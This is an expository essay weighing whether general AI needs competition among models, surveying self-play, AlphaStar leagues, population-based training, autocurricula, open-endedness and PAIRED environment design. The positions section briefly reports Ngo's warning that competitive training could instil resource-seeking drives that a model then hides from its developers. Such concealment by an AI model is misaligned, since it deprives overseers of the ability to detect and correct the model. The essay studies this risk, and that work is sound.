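# Whether artificial general intelligence requires competitive selection pressure among models to generalise

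## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could handle the whole range of intellectual work that people do, rather than one task or family of tasks. There is no agreed test for it. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a position paper from the AI company DeepMind, connects general intelligence with the ability to adapt and prosper in a wide range of environments. Researchers disagree about how a system could acquire that ability. Some think a model can become general by learning alone, from data and problems that others have prepared. Others think it has to learn among other models that compete with it.

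A model here is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted during training. Reinforcement learning is the kind of training that matters most to this dispute. The model makes attempts, a reward signal scores them, and an algorithm makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely.

### Generalisation, transfer and fixed tasks

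A model generalises when it performs well on tasks or situations that were not in its training. For example, a network trained on a million worked multiplications generalises if it also correctly multiplies a pair of numbers that was not among them. Transfer is an improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model extra training only on Kuhn poker, a card game with a three-card deck, and its score on a mathematics test rose from 73.4 to 76.4. Showing generalisation requires a test with unseen material, and showing transfer also requires knowing how the same model would have done without the extra training.

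A trained model may generalise to new cases of a task it was trained on, or to kinds of task for which nobody prepared it. The dispute over AGI concerns the second. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presents AlphaZero, a game-playing program that generalises in the first way. It plays chess positions it never saw in training well enough to have beaten the strongest chess program of its day. AlphaZero used the same learning procedure for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but each game had its own separately trained network, so no single network generalised across the three.

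Fixed-task training is training on a dataset or set of problems that does not change in response to the learner. Language models usually begin with a very large amount of it, called pretraining. The model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and the algorithm shifts the parameters to make the actual continuation more probable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and its less restricted twin Mythos 5.1 lists the training data as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Text written by another model still counts as fixed, as long as nobody rewrites it in response to the learner's progress.

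Post-training follows pretraining, and *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the dominant method for models that reason at length. A verifiable reward is computed by a program such as a proof checker, a test suite or a game engine. In the training loop that *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the trainer draws a question Q from the dataset and the model writes several candidate answers, a₁ to a_G. The question's verifier V gives each answer a reward rᵢ = V(aᵢ), which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then changes the parameters to make answers like those that earned a 1 more likely, and the loop repeats with another question.

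*K2-Think* (2025) used nearly 92,000 questions covering mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. Such training aims to maximise the expected reward over the training distribution, as *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) formulates it. This reward has a ceiling, so a model that reliably earned a 1 on every question would have nothing further to gain from the set, even if it still could not do other tasks. Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026), in *PopuLoRA*, observe that most current systems also depend on hand-curated tasks whose scope, difficulty and coverage somebody must fix in advance. The parties disagree about whether the ceiling and the hand-curation hinder the development of a general system.

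### Three things called competition

Selection pressure is any process that keeps, copies or strengthens some variants at the expense of others according to how they perform. By this definition, all reinforcement learning exerts selection pressure on answers, since one answer gains probability as another loses it. Competitive selection among models is a narrower case in which the variants are whole models and a model's success depends on doing better than other models. Researchers use the word "competition" for three training arrangements, which differ considerably in how well they fit this narrower definition.

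In self-play, a model plays against current or past copies of itself. AlphaZero is the purest case. Its network looks at a board position and gives out a set of move probabilities **p** and an estimate v of how the game will end. A search procedure looks ahead from the position and arrives at better move probabilities, **π**, from which the program picks the moves for both players. The finished game gets a score z of −1, 0 or +1, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss

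l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises bad forecasts of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those the search found, and the third penalises large parameters. The expression contains only one set of parameters, so there is no second model to keep or discard and therefore no selection among models.

When a network plays against itself, its opponent improves because each new game is against the network that has just learned from the last one. Liu and colleagues do the same with language models, having one model play both sides of a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The two rewards always add up to zero, but the result still provides information about which moves to make more likely. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, this kind of practice also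 progresses automatically from easy to hard, much like a school curriculum.

Keeping old copies as sparring partners does not by itself introduce selection. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) describes a version that adds the current model to its store of opponents after every episode, however well or badly the model has been playing. AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero, on the other hand, did select. After each round of training the new player met the best player so far, and replaced it as the source of practice games only if it won 55% of the time. Silver and colleagues dropped this step for AlphaZero, which then beat a version of AlphaGo Zero with three days' training by 60 games to 40. The two programs differed in other respects, so the match cannot tell us what the step was worth, but evidently a program can reach superhuman Go without it. (In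 work on language models the term "self-play" has lately stretched further. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) applies it to models that write problems for themselves to solve.)

A league, by contrast, needs a population, meaning a set of distinct models or programs trained or evolved together, whose members learn by playing one another. The best-known league produced AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy video game StarCraft II. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained twelve agents side by side for 44 days. Three were main agents, which tried to beat every opponent. Three "main exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the current main agents and played only against them, while six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares the exploiters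 to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws instead of trying to beat everyone. During training, the agents added frozen copies of themselves to the league, which grew to almost 900 players.

Each of the twelve had its own parameters, so one could do well while another did badly, which cannot happen when a single network plays both sides. But there was little culling in the league. Performance mainly determined who played whom, and main agents played more games against the opponents that beat them most often. League training is still used, for example in *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), which applied it to the card game Exploding Kittens.

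The remaining arrangement does cull. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, start a number of models in parallel, each with different hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each learning step. Every model trains by itself for a while and then takes a test. A model that lags copies the parameters and settings of a better one, its own are lost, and the procedure alters the copied settings slightly before training resumes. One of their applications was translation from English into German, with a standard measure of translation quality as the test score. Those models never met. They competed only in the sense that runners against the clock compete, and the texts they had to translate stayed the same throughout. (The name causes confusion, since *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, uses "population based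 training" for training against a population of different opponents.)

AlphaZero faced a challenge that grew with the learner, without any selection among models. The translation models underwent selection, but their challenge stayed fixed. Some systems combine selection with a growing challenge. In the method of Creus Castanyer and colleagues, "teacher" models earn reward by setting problems that a particular "student" model often fails but sometimes solves. Every ten steps, altered copies of the strongest teachers and students replace the weakest quarter of each group. Even if learners need a challenge that changes as they improve, it does not follow that they need selection among models.

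### Four strengths of the claim

The statement that general intelligence "needs" competition can mean several things, and evidence that settles one of them may leave the others untouched.

The strongest version of the claim is that, even in principle, no system can become general without competition among models, whatever the budget. One general system trained without such competition would refute it. Developers routinely train several versions of a model with different settings and keep the best, a practice Jaderberg and colleagues call parallel search. This is strictly a form of selection among models, but if it counted, almost every modern system would meet the requirement and there would be nothing to dispute. The interesting claim is about competition that supplies the challenges models learn from. Rivalry among humans does not count either, although language models learn from text that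 human rivals wrote.

Necessity in practice is a weaker claim. It means that a model trained alone might become general given unlimited tasks and computing power, but that nobody could afford to train it that way. A general system that a developer had actually paid to train alone would refute this claim too. Until one exists, the relevant evidence comes from comparisons at equal cost, and "equal" can be defined in different ways. Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave their single model as much computation as each member of the population, so the population of eight had several times more in total. That comparison fairly tests whether each member learns better in a population, but it does not show that training a population is cheaper.

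Sufficiency is the converse claim, that models which compete for long enough will become general. Systems that become very strong through competition but stay narrow are evidence against it. AlphaStar, for example, outranked 99.8% of officially ranked human players at StarCraft II but plays nothing else. Those who favour competition therefore attach conditions. In *Multi-agent safety* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo grants that agents which excel at Go and StarCraft do not seem to have very general cognitive skills, and puts more weight on large simulated worlds rich enough for complex interaction. This condition is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to refute, because its supporters can attribute any failure to a world that was too simple.

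Last, competition may be merely helpful, improving generalisation more than the same effort spent another way. To refute this, researchers would have to find no gain in careful comparisons across many designs and tests. Most experiments bear only on this claim. When a model trained against rivals outscores one trained alone, the result proves neither kind of necessity, since a different solitary method might have done just as well. Ngo's own position fits none of the four claims. His *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021) proposes that training many agents together is "one of the most likely ways" to build AGI. This is a forecast, and it could come true even if other routes were open.

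Competition between companies is also distinct from competition between models. AI developers compete for customers and staff, and a company can do so with a model that never interacts with another model in training. Conversely, the models in DeepMind's AlphaStar league competed with one another within a single company. Commercial pressure affects a model through the people who choose its data, tasks and release date. Ngo similarly distinguishes claims about how developers train AGI from claims about what happens once many such systems are at work in the world.

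### The positions

Leibo and colleagues argue that learners need rivals and partners because a learner on its own exhausts what its tasks can teach. In a group, they argue, each learner's progress creates new problems for the others, and they call this self-generated sequence of challenges an autocurriculum.

Other researchers agree that a general learner needs a continuing supply of new tasks, but think programs can generate these tasks without rival learners. They want open-endedness, the property of a system that keeps producing things an observer finds both new and learnable.

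The third view on capability is that ordinary training on a large dataset is enough. Its proponents expect a sufficiently broad set of text and problems to produce general skills, even though that material doesn't change in response to the learner.

The safety objection is compatible with any of these views. Ngo warns that competition could instil core motivations that form early in training and persist, such as a drive to amass resources, and that a model might learn to hide such a drive when its developers later train it for useful work.

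## The case that learners need rivals and partners

Leibo and colleagues build their argument on the link between intelligence and adapting to many environments. One of their sources, Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), puts much the same idea into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in a set E.

Here π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. An environment μ is whatever sends those observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the sum, so simple environments count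 most.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it collects reward in only one environment, which is fairly complicated. A program that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations does better, since it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. Nobody can calculate an exact score because K is not computable.

The measure captures the idea that generality means breadth. But it doesn't depend on how an agent acquired its abilities, so an agent could in principle score highly after training alone. Leibo and colleagues need two more premises to show that generality requires other learners: that hand-made environments run out, and that other learners supply new ones.

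### The problem problem

They illustrate this with a learner alone at a Go board, a grid of 19 by 19 points, who places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board with stones. Once the learner has found this by trial and error, it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the white stones get in the way of the black territory, and the trivial puzzle becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

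The example shows that an opponent can make a shallow task deep, but not that all solitary tasks are shallow. Proving theorems, for instance, needs no opponent, and mathematicians still find new theorems to prove.

Leibo and colleagues therefore rely more on a practical argument. In the years before 2019, researchers had trained agents in rich three-dimensional simulations to find their way through mazes, forage over rough ground and pass memory tests borrowed from psychology. Each simulation limits how clever its agents can become, and the only way to raise the limit is to build more simulations, which is slow work much like designing video games. Researchers call this bottleneck the "problem problem". The argument assumes that people must build the environments, so it would no longer hold if programs could build them instead.

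### How learners set one another problems

Evolution had no designer to build its environments. Leibo and colleagues argue that it got round the problem problem because each species is part of the environment of the others. Early photosynthesising organisms, for example, released most of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everything that now breathes oxygen evolved in a world those organisms had changed. The same reasoning should hold for any "adaptive unit", a term that covers an evolving species, a learning program and a human society.

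The mechanism depends on a distinction between a strategic choice and an implementation policy. In football, deciding to press the opponent is a strategic choice, and the runs and turns that carry it out are its implementation, which a player may need years to learn. If a learner gets the same payoff whatever it does while a rival plays strategy A, it has no reason to learn anything. If the rival switches to strategy B and the learner's options now earn different payoffs, the learner has a reason to master the better one. Once it has, the rival may do best to switch again. Every change of strategy creates a new implementation problem, and the resulting sequence is an autocurriculum.

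This also bears on an old problem in reinforcement learning. A learner that always does what has worked best so far (exploitation) may never find anything better, while one that experiments (exploration) gives up reward. In a changing world, a learner can explore while still following its best current estimate, because what counts as best keeps shifting and leads it into situations it would not otherwise have reached. Leibo and colleagues call this exploration by exploitation. The change need not be a threat, since an animal that drifts to an uninhabited island may find that foraging methods which failed on the crowded mainland now work.

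The rivals in these examples pose *exogenous* challenges, which come from outside the adaptive unit. Two players of a zero-sum game can drive each other to improve this way, as AlphaZero improved by playing against itself.

*Endogenous* challenges come from inside a group, when its members fail to cooperate. The standard case is a shared pasture. Each herder gets the full benefit of grazing one more animal but bears only a share of the damage, so they all keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined. One herder holding back would not be enough to save it. The group can escape by creating an institution, such as a rule that everyone punishes overgrazing. But punishing people takes effort, and each herder would rather leave it to the others, so enforcing the rule becomes a second dilemma. The group might pay watchmen, but then someone has to supervise them. Leibo and colleagues call this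 a "no-free-lunch" property, meaning that solving one social dilemma creates another elsewhere, often on a larger scale. A group could therefore generate an autocurriculum even without outside rivals.

Other theorists have proposed ways for the regress to stop. Punishment may take little effort where everyone can see a violation, as with the use of farmland. Leibo and colleagues accept that this explains some cases, but reply that monitoring often takes a lot of effort. Groups may coordinate their punishment so that no individual bears most of the burden, but coordination takes effort too. A third proposal is to link a person's reputation across many activities, but this gives cheats a motive to fake a good reputation. These replies make the regress plausible for many real groups, though Leibo and colleagues list a formal statement of it as an open question. Their evidence from artificial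 agents is also thin. In one simulation, some agents learned to punish others who overused a shared resource, which is the first step of the sequence, but they cite no simulation in which agents took the later steps.

### Malthusian reinforcement learning

*Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) had already provided a working example of rivals as a source of challenges. Its name refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that populations grow when incomes rise. In the algorithm, learners belong to species and live on "islands", which are separate copies of a simulated world. All members of a species share one neural network, which trains on their pooled experience. When a species earns high rewards on an island, more of its members play there in later episodes. As the island becomes crowded, the species' old behaviour earns less reward, and the species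 has to find a new way to live.

More precisely, a species sends a share p(i) of its members to island i, where p(i) = exp(wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ) and the w's are adjustable weights. After every episode the algorithm changes the weights by

w ← w + α Σᵢ ∇p(i) · [φ(i) − η log p(i)].

φ(i) is the average reward that the species earned on island i, and ∇p(i) is the change in the weights that would raise that island's share fastest. The constant α sets the speed of migration, and the term with η keeps a few members on the poorer islands. The total size of each species stays fixed, so growth on one island means decline on another. No species dies out and no network replaces another. The pressure on the learners comes from crowding, and not from selection among models.

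The researchers tested this with a game called Clamity. Each player is a clam larva on a map of 36 by 60 squares and sees only the 15 by 15 squares around it. It can swim or settle. Once settled, it can't move again, but it grows a shell and collects food until the episode ends at step 250. Rich patches of nutrients lie more than ten steps from the start. A larva that settles at step t collects food for 250 − t steps, so a lone learner always gains a little by settling one step earlier, and it soon learns to settle at once. When many larvae start together, shells that touch stop collecting food. Larvae can then collect more by swimming away from the crowd, and some of those that do come across the nutrients.

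After training, the researchers scored each species by placing a single member alone on an island. Those from the Malthusian archipelago swam straight to the nutrients. A learner with identical settings that had trained alone never found them. Another lone learner, which received a curiosity bonus for reaching situations it could not predict, found the nutrients only occasionally. Learners trained in a fixed group of 32 also found them, though less consistently, and eventually went back to settling immediately. Most of the benefit came from training with others, while the changing population sizes seem to have made it more reliable.

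The result is a clear case of exploration by exploitation, but Clamity is a favourable setting for it because moving away from the crowd also leads learners to food. The result is little evidence about generalisation to new kinds of task, because the learners were trained and tested on the same game.

Leibo and colleagues also studied partners in a game called Allelopathy, where players eat two kinds of shrub that suppress each other's growth. A player earns more for each shrub of the same kind it eats in a row, and drops back to the minimum when it switches. This rewards specialists, who help specialists in the other kind by eating the shrubs that suppress theirs. With 960 individuals divided among four species, the islands earned more in total and per head than with 960 members of one species. The researchers explain that a single network would have to contain both specialisms and a rule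 for deciding who does which. The benefit came from a division of labour between different networks and did not require any player to lose.

### Why rivals may not be enough

Leibo and colleagues do not think that autocurricula solve the problem problem on their own. They ask whether such sequences will produce enough variety, answer "Perhaps not", and give two reasons. The first is that rivals can keep cycling through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, and relearning the same things. The second is that other animals also compete and cooperate, yet only humans have accumulated innovation on a large scale.

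They suggest that the missing ingredient is long cultural memory, and they describe two feedback loops that could have built it up. In the *cumulative culture loop*, competition for limited resources in a growing population prompts new inventions. People copy useful inventions from one another, more people survive, and the population grows again. Larger populations are also less likely to lose a skill when one master craftsman dies.

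The *self-domestication loop* starts from the fact that a larger group gives free-riders and bullies more opportunities. Members of small societies sometimes joined forces to punish violent men, even by killing them, and over many generations this made aggression rarer. People became more tolerant of strangers, which gave communication and eventually language more room to develop. Language in turn improved gossip and coordinated punishment, and so allowed further institutions to accumulate. (How well the biological record supports such accounts is a separate matter.)

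If rivalry supplies problems but memory lets the solutions accumulate, then rivalry is only half of the explanation, and an artificial learner might acquire that memory in another way. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes large language models as trained on the accumulated output of human social cognition. On that description, a language model has a large cultural memory before it meets any rival. Leibo and colleagues wrote before such models were prominent, and they left open how to establish either loop in a computer.

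### From a shortage of problems to a shortage of data

Five years later, language models had shown how much a large dataset can do, and the argument changed. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin, Leibo and colleagues (2024) think that the bottleneck is shifting from absorbing data to creating it. An algorithm trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment could not have predicted its result, which helped lead to quantum physics. Reinforcement learners create data by acting, but in a small, unchanging world they end up repeating the same actions. A language model that trains naively on its own output loses the rarer parts of what it knew. Other agents, by contrast, keep changing the world a learner sees.

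The double-slit example is good evidence that learners need new data but weaker evidence that they need other learners, since the physicists got their data from an apparatus, not a rival. Training on existing text also does not confine a model to what people already know. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent achievements of AI a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. Reinforcement learning probably contributed to such results, so they are evidence against relying on text alone as well as against the need for rivals.

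Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues want "compounding innovation", in which each innovation opens the way to others. They look for it in three kinds of social structure and admit that each has a limit.

- In *collective living*, agents affect one another anonymously, for instance by competing for food. Crowding drives them towards unused resources, and arms races sharpen their skills. But competition alone often misses solutions that require cooperation, and in two-player zero-sum games the best players end up with a small set of strategies that beat one another in a circle.
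- In *social relationships*, agents recognise individuals and can return favours, form coalitions, deceive and imitate. Where innovation is costly, however, imitators may crowd out innovators, and then there is less worth imitating.
- In a *major transition*, a group becomes a unit in its own right, as cells did when they formed bodies. The larger unit can hold conflict among its members in check by controlling what they experience. The members tend to become simpler as a result, and the specialised castes of social insects have smaller brains. Human culture is a partial exception, because language lets people cooperate closely while moving between overlapping groups.

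The paper concedes that current multi-agent algorithms "still fail at compounding innovation", and that each mechanism has brought only partial success on its own. It proposes combining all of them, but reports no system that does. The proposal therefore rests on the analogy with biology and on partial successes such as AlphaStar.

### Putting other agents into the test

The social view also applies to how intelligence is measured. In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) object that Legg and Hutter's weighting gives almost no probability to environments containing other agents. The weighting also favours very simple tasks, at which a simple program can beat the cleverest human. They suggest that testing an agent this way might be like judging its fitness for life on Mars.

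They replace the weighting with what they name the Darwin–Wallace distribution, after the two founders of the theory of natural selection. It begins with an environment μ and m agents, all drawn at random with a preference for simplicity:

p(μ, π₁, …, πₘ) = p(μ) · p(π₁) · … · p(πₘ), where p(x) = 2^(−K(x)).

The agents then interact. After each step, an agent whose average reward so far is R dies with probability δ(1 − R)/2 + ε, and a new agent takes its place. R runs from −1 to 1, so the most successful agent dies with probability ε and the least successful with probability δ + ε. Occasionally a new environment also replaces the old one while the agents stay, which favours adaptable agents over those specialised in one environment. After i steps, the survivors form the society in which a new candidate is tested, and a higher i makes the test harder.

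This selection pressure is part of the definition of a test. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say they do not suggest constructing intelligence by such an inefficient process. Since nobody can compute the distribution, they recommend an approximation in which testers certify agents at one level and then use the best of them as the other agents in tests for the next level.

An early experiment complicates the case, because its learners scored much worse in company than alone. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, placed three simple reinforcement learners in small worlds of nine cells, where they collected rewards left behind by a moving object. Alone, each learner came close to a score of 0.5 after 10,000 steps. When all three shared the world with two capable programs and one that moved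 at random, they did no better than the random mover. Some decline was inevitable, because the agents had to share the rewards. But the three learners still scored below 0.02 when the random mover was the only other agent. When the three had the world to themselves, the better learners approached 0.2, but only after 100,000 steps.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues explain that these learners keep a table of every situation, and each additional agent multiplies the number of situations. Modern neural networks do not have this particular weakness, but the experiment still shows that other agents can make a world harder without making it more instructive. People who argue that learners need rivals tend to conflate the two.

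Later work has continued to test agents alongside other agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) extends Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence from a wide range of environments to a wide range of co-players. It scores language-model agents on how well they find opportunities for mutual gain.

### Sutskever on competition and diversity

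Ilya Sutskever, an AI researcher who co-authored the papers on the neural networks AlexNet and GPT-3, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that self-play had attracted him because it offered a way to create models from computing power alone. That matters a great deal if data is the ultimate bottleneck. But he called the older form of self-play "too narrow". He said agents that compete this way become good at negotiation, conflict, strategy and certain social skills, and he did not expect much beyond that.

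This is much more modest than an older argument that the LessWrong post *An observation on self play* quotes and connects with Sutskever. In that argument, rivals of similar ability always challenge one another, and since each can win only by outsmarting the rest, all of them should become more intelligent without bound. That follows only if greater intelligence always brings a further advantage in the game. Sutskever's later remark about narrow skills suggests that in ordinary competitive games it does not.

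Sutskever did think self-play survives in a different form. In debate, or in training where one model writes a proof and another checks it, a model has an incentive to find another's mistakes. He also described how competition could produce a diversity of approaches. He believes language models from different companies resemble one another because their pretraining data is much the same. If several agents work on a problem and can see what the others are trying, an agent may decide that a popular approach isn't worth repeating and look for a different one. Sutskever values this diversity because he expects diminishing returns from adding identical copies of even a very good researcher.

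### How strong each claim is

None of these researchers shows that a general system is impossible in principle without rivals, and most do not claim that it is. Leibo and colleagues come closest to claiming that rivals are necessary in practice. They hold that building environments by hand cannot scale indefinitely, and that a research programme which only copies the abilities of individual humans is "likely incomplete". They deny that rivals are sufficient, since autocurricula without cultural memory may go in circles. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues claim only that a system with all their mechanisms is more likely to succeed, and they would let engineers build in some of these, such as curiosity, by hand. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues include the presence of other agents in their definition of intelligence, which is a claim about tests and leaves the method of training open. Sutskever considers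 competition helpful for some skills and for variety.

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) makes the case in the boldest terms, maintaining that transformative AI is reachable "only if we see it as fundamentally many, not one". But its argument is more about how agents work in groups than about how each of them learns. For example, it warns that a cautious managing agent in a single hierarchy might suppress a wild hypothesis that would have had a chance in a looser community.

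Evans and colleagues also consider the picture of a single, self-improving superhuman mind almost certainly wrong, and expect more powerful AI to come from richer social systems. Part of their evidence comes from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning includes debates between different points of view, and the researchers found that strengthening these debates improved accuracy, which is a good reason to value disagreement in reasoning. But they also report that the debates appear when training rewards only correct answers, so a single model can learn to reason this way without a rival.

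Leibo and Graepel, who wrote the 2019 paper with two others, also co-wrote the report by Genewein and colleagues, together with Legg and Hutter. The report lists four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence: further scaling, new paradigms, AI that improves itself and large collectives of agents. It also raises the possibility that data generated by agents acting in simulations and the real world will overcome a shortage of training data fairly smoothly, and it does not make rivalry a condition.

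## The case for endless new tasks without rivalry

Researchers who favour open-endedness accept that hand-made tasks run out, but they see rivals as only one possible source of new ones. They care whether the tasks stay new to the learner and within its reach.

### A definition of open-endedness

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness relative to an observer. A system produces a sequence of artefacts X₁, X₂ and so on, such as research papers, aircraft designs or successive versions of a game-playing program. The observer studies the artefacts up to time t and then predicts a later one, X_T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E denotes an average over random outcomes.

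The sequence is *novel* if

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words, take an observer who stopped learning at time t. However surprising that observer finds a later artefact, a still more surprising one comes after it. The sequence is *learnable* if

∀T, ∀t < t′ < T: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)],

which means that someone who has seen more of the history always predicts a given later artefact better. A system is open-ended for an observer if its artefacts are both novel and learnable. Physics is an informal example. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier work makes each step easier to follow.

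Two imaginary televisions show why the definition needs both novelty and learnability. The first shows pure static, in which every value of every pixel is equally likely. An observer who watches for a while learns this distribution and makes better predictions. But once the observer's model matches the distribution, only chance error remains and later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the static is learnable but no longer novel. On the second television, someone keeps switching to a channel that shows a different, arbitrarily chosen kind of noise. Every switch brings a surprise, so the sequence is novel, but it is not learnable because the old channels give no clue to the next one.

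AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, meets both conditions for open-endedness if the artefacts are its successive versions during training. It plays winning moves that human professionals would rarely choose. People can improve their results against it by studying its play, yet later versions beat even a player who has learned from the earlier ones. Whether it counts as open-ended depends on the observer, since an oracle that already knew perfect play would see nothing new. Open-endedness also does not guarantee full coverage of a field. Hughes and colleagues note that a search for weaknesses found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and were simple enough for amateurs to learn. They call AlphaGo narrow because playing Go against itself cannot lead to discoveries that combine insights from different fields.

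Models trained on a fixed dataset are the opposite case, general but not open-ended. An observer who had learned to model the same data would eventually stop being surprised by their output, as with the static. Hughes and colleagues qualify this. They note that human memory is too small to hold the data, so the models may look open-ended to us, and that developers retrain them on new material. They add that a model may recombine ideas in its prompt without limit if something external, such as a proof checker, can verify which combinations are valid.

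They do not say that AGI requires open-endedness. By AGI they mean human-level performance on a wide range of tasks, and they credit existing models with significant progress towards it. Their claim is about *superhuman* intelligence, which would have to make discoveries that no human could. They doubt that anyone could efficiently collect a dataset that teaches this skill in advance, because people seldom record how ideas and inventions actually develop. (They also forecast that scaling up training on passive data would soon plateau, which is a separate dispute.)

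### Choosing tasks by regret

Environment design is the most developed method for keeping tasks new and within reach. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, start from an environment with some features left open, such as a grid in which the walls, the starting point and the goal can go anywhere. One choice of these features, written θ, gives one level. A teacher program proposes a level, a student attempts it, and the teacher looks for levels on which the student has high regret:

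Regret(π, θ) = max over π* of V^θ(π*) − V^θ(π).

V^θ(π) is student π's expected score on level θ, and the maximum is the best score that any way of playing could achieve there. Training concentrates on levels where the gap between the two, called regret, is large. As the student improves on those levels, the regret falls and the teacher has to find others.

Suppose the teacher can choose among three mazes, with scores from 0 to 1:

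| Maze | Best achievable score | Student's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Winding corridors | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Goal walled in on all sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A teacher that picks at random spends two thirds of the training on mazes from which the student learns little or nothing. A teacher that minimises the student's score picks the third maze, which is impossible. A teacher that maximises regret picks the winding corridors. If training then raises the student's score there to 0.75, the regret drops to 0.05 and the teacher needs a new maze.

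Nobody knows the best achievable score on an unsolved level, so the algorithm PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) estimates it with a second student. The teacher builds a level, and the protagonist (the student the developers want to train) and the antagonist each attempt it several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average. The teacher and the antagonist receive this number as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

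The teacher gets no reward for an impossible level because both students fail it. If students also score more for finishing quickly, the teacher gets the most reward for the easiest level that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not. Once the protagonist has mastered such levels, the teacher gets a reward only for harder ones. Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium, with the teacher and antagonist acting as one side, the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret. They acknowledge that such training does not always converge.

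The researchers then tested students on human-designed mazes. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED's students reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for students of the worst-case teacher and none for those trained on random levels. In another, called Maze, PAIRED's students succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two groups in none. The researchers also ran the worst-case method with whole populations of teachers and students, but these students learned to solve mazes only about as complex as those that randomly trained students could solve, so adding competitors did not help while the teacher had the wrong reward. All the mazes followed the same rules, however, so the experiment shows generalisation only to new cases of a familiar task, and even there PAIRED's students failed in most trials.

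### Whether PAIRED counts as competition

PAIRED complicates the case for tasks without rivals because its antagonist earns reward by outscoring the protagonist. Its equilibrium proof treats the teacher and the antagonist as a single player in a zero-sum game against the protagonist. No network copies or replaces another, so PAIRED does not involve selection among models in the strict sense. But the antagonist's rivalry shapes the tasks the protagonist learns from, so people who think learners need rivals can fairly cite PAIRED.

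The method does not need the conflict, though. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes PAIRED with both students maximising their own scores, so that only the teacher gains from the gap between them. It also presents a method with only one student. A generator draws levels at random, and the student first attempts each one without learning from it so that the program can estimate the regret. The program stores the levels with high estimates, and the student learns only from those. One way to estimate regret is to subtract the score the student now predicts for a level from its best score there so far. If its best score is 0.8 and it now predicts 0.3, the estimate is 0.5.

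This method did significantly better than PAIRED on mazes designed by people and on simulated Formula 1 tracks, neither of which the students had seen in training. In the racing experiments, PAIRED's teacher often exploited accidental differences between its two students by producing simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist.

Jiang and colleagues still analyse the arrangement mathematically as a game between student and teacher, but this teacher consists of a random generator and a rule for sorting levels. Neither learns, so no model is getting better at beating the student. Choosing levels to suit the student is no more a form of rivalry than choosing homework to suit a pupil. Regret-based design therefore does not depend on competition among models, even though its best-known algorithm uses such competition.

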